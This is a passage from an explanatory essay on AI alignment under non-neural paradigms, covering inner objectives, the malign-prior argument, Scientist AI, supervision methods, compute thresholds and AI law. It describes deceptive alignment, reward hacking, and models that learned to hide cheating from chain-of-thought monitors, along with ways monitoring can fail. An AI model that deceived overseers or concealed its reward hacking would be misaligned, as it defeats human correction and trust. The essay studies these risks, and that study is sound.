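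Psychologists could supply some of the model of human error, but people's wishes and mistakes are too varied for anyone to list by hand. The most complete source is probably a language model, which has learned from an enormous record of people explaining what they want and regretting what they did. In a hybrid assistance game, the language model would provide information about human preferences, and explicit code would make the machine aim to satisfy those preferences. That would give Byrnes's observer in the ice cream queue a reason to care what Ahmed wants. But the machine would still be searching for plans that score well under a neural network's model of people, with the same danger that the best-scoring plans are the ones the network gets wrong.

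## Goals that arise inside programs found by search

Even a perfect specification may not become the system's own goal. If developers find a system by searching through candidate programs, the specification only determines which candidates score well. The winning program may plan towards a goal of its own, called an inner objective, which has to match the intended goal only in the cases the developers tested.

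Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the idea its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through options, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A chess engine is an optimizer by this definition. A bottle cap isn't one, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching.

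In one example, developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the second agent may go straight to the furniture. It can still plan a route, but the route leads to the wrong thing. This isn't specification gaming, because the reward was correct.

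The same thing could happen in program synthesis. Suppose each instruction in a language takes 4 bits, and recognising red takes one instruction while recognising a door takes five. Two programs contain the same route planner, but one looks for doors and the other looks for red things. Both pass every test, but the second is 16 bits shorter, so a system that prefers short programs rates it 65,536 times as probable. A single test with a blue door would eliminate the second program, but the developers would have to think of including one.

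The search in this example compares programs by their results, not directly by their goals, and it uses no weights or gradients. More tests may not help if a program can model its own training, because it could pass them to further its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

### When a search favours planners

A program can play perfect tic-tac-toe with a few fixed rules, so a search can succeed without finding one that plans. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this changes as tasks become more varied. Suppose a search can apply 1,000 bits of selection, each of which halves the number of remaining candidates. It can use all 1,000 to tune fixed rules, divided among the situations the program will face. Or it can use 400 to find a planner that contributes 10 bits of its own in every situation, and divide the other 600 among the situations. The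 table shows the total for each situation.

| Different situations | Fixed rules only | With a planner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 bits | 70 bits |
| 40 | 25 bits | 25 bits |
| 100 | 10 bits | 16 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 10.6 bits |

The planner is better once there are more than 40 situations. These numbers are invented, and the model assumes that no rule is useful in more than one situation. Still, it gives a reason to expect inner objectives more in general-purpose systems than in narrow ones.

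A preference for short programs can have the same effect even without variety. Listing 1,000 turns through one long maze takes 2,000 bits, at 2 bits per turn. If a general route-finding program takes only 400 bits, the search will select it, even though candidate programs were tested on only one maze.

All this is theory. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave no concrete examples, because they expected inner objectives mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Their closest case is evolution, which selected for reproduction without using gradients and produced people, who make plans and sometimes decide not to have children. They warn that the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny. Evolution is good evidence that a search can produce planners with their own goals without gradient descent, but weaker evidence about explicit code, because the brains it produced are networks of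 neurons. Ofria's self-copying programs, which stopped copying when they received the test's inputs, were explicit code but did no planning. Neither case is a clear example of an explicit program that plans towards an unintended goal.

### The universal prior

The most extreme version of the argument concerns a predictor, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, that considers every possible program. As in program synthesis, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. This weighting is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. The predictor discards programs that contradict the data and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), if some program generates the data exactly, the number of wrong predictions is at most proportional to the length of the shortest such program.

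No computer can calculate this prior. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents the method as a failed attempt to meet two reasonable computability requirements, and critically examines the claim that it is a useful ideal for machine learning.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by a sceptic, traces the claim that this prior is "malign" to a 2016 blog post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail. It has five main premises:

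1. The prior considers only a program's length, so a short program keeps its full weight even if it would take trillions of years to run.
2. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of them.
3. Some of these beings work out that people in other universes use the prior to make decisions, and want to influence those decisions.
4. The beings control the part of their universe that the program reads out as its prediction. They can predict accurately for years and then give a false answer when something important depends on it.
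5. Such a program is about as short as the shortest honest program that fits the same data, or shorter.

The fifth premise is the hardest to assess. An honest program has to describe our universe and then specify whose observations to predict. The beings would concentrate on people making important decisions, so their program needs less information to pick out the right observer. Xu's rough guesses imply that this focus multiplies their program's weight by between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to making it 30 to 40 bits shorter. Xu also guesses that a program for a universe with such beings, perhaps based on the Game of Life, would take 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits). Nobody knows how many bits the honest program needs, so these guesses can't establish which program is shorter, and every 10 bits of difference changes the ratio of their weights about a thousandfold.

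One objection is that a program that predicts accurately and then switches to deliberately false predictions must be longer than one that stays accurate. Xu replies that the program contains no instruction to switch, because the beings make that decision while it runs. Another objection is that simulating other universes would use more of the beings' resources than it was worth. Xu accepts that this is possible, but thinks beings with enough computing power might still do it. If many civilisations wanted different things, their influence might cancel out, unless one of them had a much simpler universe than the others and therefore most of the weight.

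Cole Wyeth once rejected the argument but now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw (*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, 2025). Solomonoff's method doesn't assume that the predictor is a computer inside the world it predicts, so its data could just as well come from the inside of a star. If the data come from a robot's sensors, that needs explaining, and simulators interested in decision-makers would explain it. But Wyeth also lists many conditions the simulators would have to meet, such as evolving fairly early in their universe, caring a great deal about other universes and having enormous computing power. Their program also loses weight over time as the interventions it predicts fail to happen. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

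Any real system could only approximate the prior, for example by limiting programs' length and running time. A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post points out that such a system's total error can exceed that of any program within these limits by at most about that program's length in bits. Another replies that a program with its own goal could stay well within this margin by choosing when to be wrong. If the program used for comparison is 1,000 bits long, and a prediction that gives the truth a 1-in-1,000 chance adds about 10 bits of error, the margin allows about 100 such predictions, which could all come at critical moments.

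The time limit deals with simulated civilisations, since it would usually rule out even a program that simulated our own universe. AlexNot, which spends about 30 seconds on a puzzle, can't simulate the evolution of intelligent life. So the original argument doesn't seem to apply to any program synthesis system people could build. The ordinary problem remains, because a much smaller program could also predict well and have a goal of its own. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, also thinks a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff's method, so avoiding that method may not be enough.

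### What a non-neural design would change

The preference for short programs probably makes inner objectives more likely. A limit on running time should make them less likely, because planning takes time. But Hubinger and colleagues warn that it could also make the remaining planners worse, by favouring goals that are quick to calculate. For example, a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain is a different goal that takes much less time to calculate.

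A restricted language offers the strongest protection. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can't plan, and neither can a program that only combines pen strokes. This follows from what the language can express, so it doesn't depend on experiments. But a language too limited to express planning may also be too limited for a general-purpose system. Designers could add a planner by hand and write its goal themselves, which would reduce the need for the search to find another planner. However, if the planner relies on a learned estimate of what is good, as AlphaZero does, that estimate can still be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

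Explicit code also makes it easier to reject candidates for what they contain. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested selecting systems partly by their internal workings, or even by proofs about them, but considered this out of reach because people understood so little of what happened inside neural networks. Vesper's second AI agent already does something similar with code by reading each candidate. An engineer reading the maze program would probably notice if it had "red" where it should have had "door".

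This advantage shrinks as programs grow and their concepts lose recognisable names. Even in a short program, inspection can miss goals that arise later. The universe simulator in Xu's argument would contain only simple rules and a starting pattern. A person could understand every line and find no goal, because the beings with goals appear only when the program runs. A more realistic case is a short learning algorithm that acquires its goals from experience after someone has inspected it.

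Searching without gradients gives little protection. Gradient descent improves a system in small steps, so it can find a planner only if most partly built versions also improve the score. Genetic programming has much the same limitation, but an exhaustive search doesn't, and neither does a language model that writes a complete planner in one go. Removing gradients could therefore make planners easier to find. On the other hand, Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a search in small steps tends to first produce planners with a rough substitute for the intended goal, because the substitute needs fewer working parts. An exhaustive search wouldn't have that bias. Both points rest on informal reasoning that Hubinger and colleagues didn't test.

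### Scientist AI

LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research group, wants to avoid inner goals by changing what training rewards. Its proposal, Scientist AI, is built around a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals for what its estimates cause. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that training would be unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

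The first step is to change the training data. A language model learns to continue a text that claims the Earth is flat. Scientist AI would instead receive a record that a particular source made this claim in a particular year, and would estimate separately whether the claim is true. Human expressions of ambition or self-preservation would become evidence about people rather than behaviour to imitate. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed set of data.

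Training must also ignore the consequences of the predictions. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the published forecast is 20%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is 90%, because customers panic. Both forecasts are accurate, but the second has a lower average squared error (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). If developers rewarded the predictor for its accuracy after publication, it could learn to cause bank failures. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of feedback, as well as choosing between versions of the predictor by their results in use. Later events can be used only as data for a future training run.

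Separate, audited code would control how the predictions are used. In the bank example, it could select the less harmful of the two accurate forecasts. It would also use the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withhold the answer if the increase was too large.

The main theorem says that, at any stage of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

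R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with about the same training error, before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 people over 100 critical messages each, and the predictor wrongly approves all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. They argue that C is small because training never rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

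The theorem follows in a few lines from its assumptions, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. A single inner goal could produce all 10,000 mistakes, so it is wrong to assume that they are independent. Bengio and colleagues say the theorem doesn't require independence, but without it we can infer little about R from the figure of 10^−20,000. If training favours compact planners, as Hubinger and colleagues expect, C could also be large. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner would still have to make a rare pattern of errors, which training penalises, or reveal itself in the explanations the system gives. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate either number directly, and that tests could show that R is too large but couldn't prove that it is small.

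Safety in this argument is also relative to the ideal posterior, so a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly could count as safe even if the posterior underestimates a danger. This matters for the malign-prior argument, because Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that favours short descriptions. They reply that the posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without becoming such an agent, and that this model would make the system more cautious by predicting the agent's harms. That works if the model describes the agent's effects accurately, but in Xu's scenario the simulated beings choose the answers, including those about harm.

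The argument does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, deliberately manipulated data, groups of interacting predictors or the safety of agents built around the predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the system that labels the data must achieve but do not provide such a system. They report no experiments and leave testing their main assumptions to future work. To gather evidence, they suggest retraining an existing language model with their method, although the full design would start from scratch.

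The predictor would still be a neural network. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, classify Scientist AI as safety by design, but note that it still relies on neural networks, though it doesn't train them in the usual way. They think finding out whether it could be combined with current training methods would take substantial research.

If Scientist AI worked, changing the data and the training objective could give developers much of the protection against inner goals that people hope to get from a new paradigm. The selection criterion would matter for explicit code too. A program synthesis system that kept whichever trading programs earned the most money would be selecting them for their effects on the world, even if every program was short and readable.

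## Supervision by people, other AI systems and governments

Neither proofs nor careful training can guarantee that a system has the right goal, so people also have to watch what it does and be able to stop it. Developers created most of today's methods for doing this while working with language models. Many would also work on other kinds of AI, but one of the most useful, reading a model's written reasoning, might not.

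### Which methods would carry over

The table shows what six common methods need from the supervised system, and what could replace them if that system were made of explicit code.

| Method | Needs a neural network? | Needs a language model? | Equivalent for explicit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback on outputs | No | No, but works best on one | The same ratings, used to score candidates |
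| Reading written reasoning | No | Yes, in its present form | A log of the steps the program took |
| Probes of internal activity | Yes | No | Reading the program's variables |
| Behavioural tests | No | No | The same tests |
| AI assistants that help people judge | No | No, though the assistant usually is one | The same assistants, reading code and logs |
| Limits on what the system can access | No | No | The same limits |

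Human feedback looks easy to transfer, because people can rate a delivery plan whatever produced it. With language models, though, it relies on the imitation learning that came first. Developers often train the model to maximise

reward − β × ln(p / p₀)

where p is the probability the model now gives its answer, p₀ is the probability it gave that answer before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, raising an answer's probability from 1% to 50% costs about 0.4. Raising it from one in a billion to 50% costs about 2. The penalty keeps the model close to what a person might have written, and away from bizarre answers that happen to fool the raters.

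A system that learns from reward alone has no sensible starting behaviour to stay close to. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that the reward would have to build the system's behaviour from nothing, so keeping it close to its starting behaviour would only stop it from learning. He accepts that a language model trained too hard on human ratings tends to produce harmless nonsense, such as the word "bean" repeated over and over. A capable planner trained the same way could instead pursue a strange goal competently.

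Probes work on a neural network's activations, so they could not be used on ordinary code. An engineer could inspect the program's variables instead, which is easier if somebody knows what they mean. Brain-like AGI would probably have activity to probe, but it would keep changing its own weights as it learned, so a probe that detected deception might stop working within a couple of months.

Behavioural tests can be used on any AI system, but the results apply only to the system as it was during the test. A chess engine that loses with one second per move may win with an hour, so testers of a search-heavy system have to decide how much computing time to allow. A system that keeps learning is harder to test because, as Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 1*, it might fail to understand something when testers ask about it but work it out later.

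Of the forms of supervision, limits on what a system can access depend least on how the system works internally. Hackers who took over the camera software on DARPA's quadcopter couldn't affect its flight, and the same would have been true if that software had been a neural network. But such limits only restrain systems whose owners choose to apply them.

### How fragile readable reasoning already is

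When a language model writes out its reasoning before it acts, supervisors can read that reasoning for plans to cheat. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that this could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. They used a language model to monitor o3-mini for reward hacking in programming tasks, and this worked even when the monitor was a weaker model, GPT-4o.

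The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intentions while they continued to cheat.

Google later saw a similar effect by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; main figures quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

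Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silently. If the 26% rise applies to shortcuts as a whole, it took 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while a supervisor who only counted suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. This was one small run that produced no released model, so the sizes may differ elsewhere. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was worth reading, but it had become a very poor measure of how often the model cheated.

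Two other developments threaten this method. Cheng points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it didn't exist yet. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its thinking by passing numbers through the same layers repeatedly, without writing anything down.

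So a change of paradigm might remove a safeguard that language models are in danger of losing anyway. Explicit code could provide a better one, since a log can record the steps a program actually took, and penalising the program's behaviour wouldn't change what the logging software writes. The system must not be able to edit that software, as Eurisko's heuristics could have. In practice, people would need another AI to go through the log, because a search that examines 60,000 positions per second, as AlphaZero's did, would produce 216 million entries in an hour.

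### Weaker AIs supervising stronger ones

Amplified oversight uses trusted but weaker AI systems to check stronger ones. Byrnes thinks it is unlikely to help after a paradigm change, partly because developers would have no suitable supervisor. He considers today's language models basically trustworthy but not competent enough to make a huge difference, and he doesn't know how to make even a weak AI of the new kind trustworthy.

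Byrnes wrote this in 2025, and language models have become much more competent since. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an unsolved problem, but in November 2026 Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. A model that can do such work can probably follow much of what a stronger system is doing. It is less clear whether it is still as trustworthy as earlier models, because much of the improvement has come from the kind of reward training that Byrnes blames for lying and cheating.

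He also worries that supervision could corrupt the supervisor. If a strong AI's motives change as it discovers new ideas and options, the motives of the AI that checks its work may change too, because it has to learn the same ideas. The danger is greater for a supervisor that keeps learning than for a language model with fixed weights. Developers can give the language model the background it needs, take its verdict and then restart it from the same saved copy. This would prevent gradual drift, though a persuasive argument could still mislead the model within a session.

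Byrnes's remaining objection is that spot-checking a long project would be hardly easier than redoing it. For example, an AI might spend six months working out the strategy for a new company and make 10,000 decisions along the way. Supporters of amplified oversight might have a slower but trusted AI check one decision in a thousand, or ten in total. But each decision builds on what the first AI has learned about customers, suppliers and its own earlier mistakes, so the supervisor would have to learn most of this before it could judge any of the ten.

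How much this matters depends on the work. Lean can check a proof however it was found, and GPT-4o could catch o3-mini cheating though it was the weaker programmer. A company strategy is much closer to the case Byrnes has in mind. Boards and auditors supervise managers who know far more than they do by demanding records and reserving some decisions for themselves, but they sometimes fail, and an AI could be harder to supervise than a human manager.

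The objection is also weaker for a system that learns by writing code. DreamCoder, for example, stored what it learned as new functions in a library. A supervisor could read what had been added since the last check, as programmers review changes to shared software. Brain-like AGI would store six months of experience as small changes to a huge number of weights, which nobody can review in the same way. Reviewing code works only while the additions are few and clear enough to follow.

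People might also use AI of the new kind to help solve alignment. Byrnes expects this help to come too late. He thinks that by the time such an AI could do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it, because that would take only a little more work on methods it already had, while alignment would still need new concepts. This argument, like much of his pessimism about supervision, depends on how quickly he thinks the new systems would improve.

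### Byrnes's estimates of computing power and speed

Byrnes guesses that something like one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train and run an AI about as capable and fast as a person. Once the new paradigm does anything impressive, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast about language models, the same progress takes researchers and AI systems millions of person-years of work.

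He expects this to take two years at most, and possibly almost no time, because one training run could turn a seemingly irrelevant system into a superhuman one. Training from scratch might take a couple of weeks, and tens of thousands of actors around the world could do it once the method was known.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes of data, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The brain's learning method must therefore be fairly compact. The same design, unchanged, allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes thinks this ability comes mostly from the cortex, which has around 100 million similar units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Researchers have proposed dozens of contradictory theories of what that algorithm is. He infers that they have yet to discover something important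 and relatively simple.

Byrnes's model for the short step from impressive to superhuman AI is AlphaZero. Building a program that could teach itself chess up to the level of a skilled player was hard, but the same program needed little extra work to go far beyond that level. Language models reached human level in many subjects by imitating human text, which Byrnes thinks gave them a fast start but limits how far they can go. A system that had to work everything out for itself would start slowly but would not have that limit. If its developers got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain, which would become much more useful once somebody understood the general method.

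He puts the burden of proof on people who expect a slower transition. In his view, they have to name something that would let a system do impressive work but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of anything that would.

Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before any company has released an AI of the new kind, because a developer who needs little computing power doesn't need customers to pay for it, and engineers could improve the system instead of preparing it for release. If he is right, most supervisors would have no released system to examine, no incident reports from users and no years of experience with weaker versions. The only realistic way he sees to slow things down is for a single group to keep the method secret, stay well ahead and use its lead for testing. He thinks that would gain months at best.

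### Why it might take longer and need more

The argument from the genome shows that a short description of a learning method exists, but it doesn't show that people are close to finding one. Short programs can be extremely hard to find. In the earlier example with 16 primitives, an unguided search through all programs of 20 instructions would take 38 billion years, although each program fits in 80 bits. Researchers don't have to search blindly, but neuroscientists have studied the cortex for many decades without finding its algorithm. The genome's length may also understate how long the description needs to be, because a growing brain relies on cell machinery that the genome doesn't have to describe from scratch.

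The compute estimate is even less certain. Byrnes bases it on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and other researchers could reasonably disagree. He points out that the relationship between computing power and performance can differ greatly between learning algorithms, as it does between transformers and an older kind of network. A different algorithm could therefore need much less compute, but we can't estimate how much less from this comparison.

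So far, the big gains in AI have come with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many improvements to algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In its hypothetical example, a "mixture of experts", which uses only part of a network for each word, makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. If the next important idea behaves like this, a hobbyist with one gaming GPU could try it and see almost no benefit, so a company with a data centre would notice its value first. Davidson concludes that this effect is probably only a small obstacle to AI speeding up its own development without more chips.

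In an addition from July 2026, Byrnes replies that the long history of such improvements comes largely from language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and computation, which brain-like AGI wouldn't share. This is consistent with the rest of his view, but it makes his prediction hard to test before the new paradigm exists, because evidence about language models can hardly count against it.

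His figures don't apply to every alternative, either. A search-heavy system might be cheap to build but very expensive to run. Suppose a good search heuristic leaves two options at each step of a plan, and one GPU can search all ten-step plans in one second. Searching all 20-step plans would take it 17 minutes, 30-step plans 12 days and 40-step plans 34 years. A better heuristic would help, but if long plans needed a whole data centre, only a few organisations could run the system at full strength, and governments would have a much better chance of finding them.

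### Compute thresholds

Governments use the amount of computation in training as a warning sign because a developer can estimate it in advance. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, which also cover safety plans and incident reports for the most powerful models.

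Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need about a thousandth of the training computation that language models needed in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations. A more cautious guess is based on the computation a human brain does in its first 32 years, which is about 3 × 10^23 operations if the brain performs the equivalent of 3 × 10^14 per second. Estimates of the brain's speed differ enormously. The table is based on a gaming GPU that does 10^14 useful operations per second.

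| Training run | Operations | Time on one gaming GPU | Distance below 10^25 (EU) | Distance below 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times less than PaLM | 2.5 × 10^21 | About 10 months | 4,000 times | 40,000 times |
| A brain's first 32 years | 3 × 10^23 | 95 years | 33 times | 330 times |
| At the EU's threshold | 10^25 | 3,200 years | None | 10 times |
| At California's threshold | 10^26 | 32,000 years | Above it | None |

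Twenty gaming GPUs could finish the smallest run in about two weeks if they worked together efficiently. The run of 3 × 10^23 operations would take 100 of them about a year. Renting data-centre chips for that run would cost roughly $400,000, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Even if Byrnes's estimate of the computing power needed is 100 times too low, a small company could still train such a system far below both thresholds.

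Language models have begun to fall below these compute thresholds too. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

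David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower threshold, 10^25 operations, would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher. Even the lower threshold is 33 times too high to cover the run modelled on a brain. One low enough to cover that run would also apply to many ordinary models.

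International agreements have the same weakness. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal that would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computation than the plan assumed, smaller groups of chips become dangerous sooner. One reply notes that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, so frontier models may still need as much computation as the plan assumed. This kind of monitoring would fail completely for an AI trained on 20 gaming GPUs.

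Thresholds also depend on what counts as training. RHO's search for robot controllers used little compute, but the coding agent that wrote them relied on a language model whose training used vastly more. If regulators count only the search, the finished program's total is tiny, but if they count everything that went into the language model, nearly all new software would soon be over the limit. A search-heavy system may also do most of its computing after its release, which neither threshold covers.

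### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The 2023 rules rate a chip mainly by its "total processing performance", which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, reaches about 660 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 5,280. The limit was 4,800, so Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China.

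Export controls can cover gaming hardware, but they can't remove the GPUs that people already own, and a card just under the limit is nearly as good as one just over it. The limit is also based on how fast a chip can multiply numbers, a measure that suits neural networks. But SAT solvers and many other search programs spend most of their time following rules and looking things up, usually on ordinary processors. AlexNot solves its puzzles on an ordinary processor. A country that couldn't buy any AI chips could still build a large purely symbolic system.

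Chips would still matter after training because they would limit how many copies of an AI could run. If each copy of a human-level AI needs its own gaming GPU, a group with 20 GPUs has the equivalent of 20 workers, and a company with a million has the equivalent of a million. Export controls would then limit how many copies a country could run. Byrnes would answer that a sufficiently capable AI could steal or earn access to more chips. The security of existing data centres would therefore be important even if the AI threatening them was trained elsewhere.

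### What the law counts as AI

The EU's AI Act defines AI broadly enough to include systems that don't use neural networks. Its definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. According to an explanatory note in the Act, this includes logic-based and knowledge-based approaches as well as machine learning, but not software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

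The legal distinction between AI and other software can produce odd results. Guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025 treat early medical expert systems as AI, so a program like MYCIN would probably qualify. They give a chess program with a traditional search and a hand-written evaluation as an example of software that doesn't qualify. By that standard, Stockfish may have legally become AI only when its developers added a neural network, although it already played far better than any person.

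The strictest duties apply to a narrower group. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations covers only general-purpose AI "models", which the Act describes as capable of a wide range of tasks. The Act mentions training on large amounts of data but doesn't require it, so a broad symbolic system might count. The Commission's guidelines from July 2025 suggest treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The run modelled on a brain would pass that test if the system could generate language, but Byrnes's smaller run wouldn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, so European regulators could respond to an unexpectedly capable system.

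California's law covers "foundation models", which developers train on a broad set of data, so a system built from hand-written knowledge would fall outside it, whatever its size. The law requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. A small group with a new paradigm would be exempt from that requirement because of its method, its limited computing power and its low revenue.

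Political arguments about AI may also overlook systems other than language models. Byrnes complains that campaigns to pause AI concentrate on language models, which lets researchers who want to replace those models present themselves as the campaigns' allies. He has seen the alternatives described as controllable, robust or interpretable, and thinks the people who say this are mostly sincere but mistaken. An exemption for AI that is "safe by design" would be risky if the design guaranteed only that engineers could read the learning algorithm.

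### Rules based on capability

A rule about what a system can do wouldn't depend on how the system works. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft law from Anthropic that would block a model if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In principle, the law would apply to a language model, a theorem prover that breaks encryption and a program that designs pathogens.

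Some measures of capability apply only to certain kinds of AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies pace their work partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. They would agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. This measure doesn't apply to chess engines, and it wouldn't apply to brain-like AGI, which wouldn't go through this kind of pretraining.

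Loss is an unreliable measure of capabilities even for language models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning had raised the scores without changing the loss, and Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning.

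Anthropic would prefer to combine measures of what the finished system can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI it does itself. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. All of this could apply to explicit code or to a hybrid, although testers would need new tests for a system that didn't communicate in words. They would also have to run the system with as much computing time as a determined user could afford, and repeat the tests if it kept learning.

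The drawback of a capability rule is that developers can test what a system can do only after building it, whereas they can calculate the size of a training run before it starts. With language models, the previous version gives some idea of what the next will be able to do. If Byrnes is right, the previous version of the new system would be an unimpressive research demonstration on somebody's home computer. A capability rule would apply to its successor as soon as it became dangerous, but inspectors would have no reason to visit before then.

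## What past changes of paradigm show

How much governments should prepare for an AI trained on 20 gaming GPUs depends on how likely a new paradigm is. The most direct evidence comes from past cases where AI researchers changed their main method.

### From perceptrons to statistics

Neural and symbolic AI are about equally old. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by searching through steps of symbolic logic. Two years later Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights.

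A single layer can't represent some simple rules. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should fire when exactly one of them is 1. It fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then their sum is also greater than t, so no choice of weights can stop the unit from firing when both inputs are 1.

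Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A second layer removes this particular limit, but few researchers knew how to train one. The proofs applied only to simple networks, but many people took them to apply to neural networks in general. By the 1970s, according to Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, the field was ready to abandon neural networks.

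Until the late 1980s, symbolic AI dominated the field, and companies spent heavily on expert systems such as XCON. Symbolic AI lost its position mainly because of cost, as a useful system needed too many rules, which made projects slow and expensive (Hao, 2019, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*).

Researchers then turned to methods that find patterns in data. In the 1990s and 2000s these included Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilities, and support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples by the widest possible gap. Neural networks were another such method, but researchers did not favour them.

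### Deep learning and the transformer

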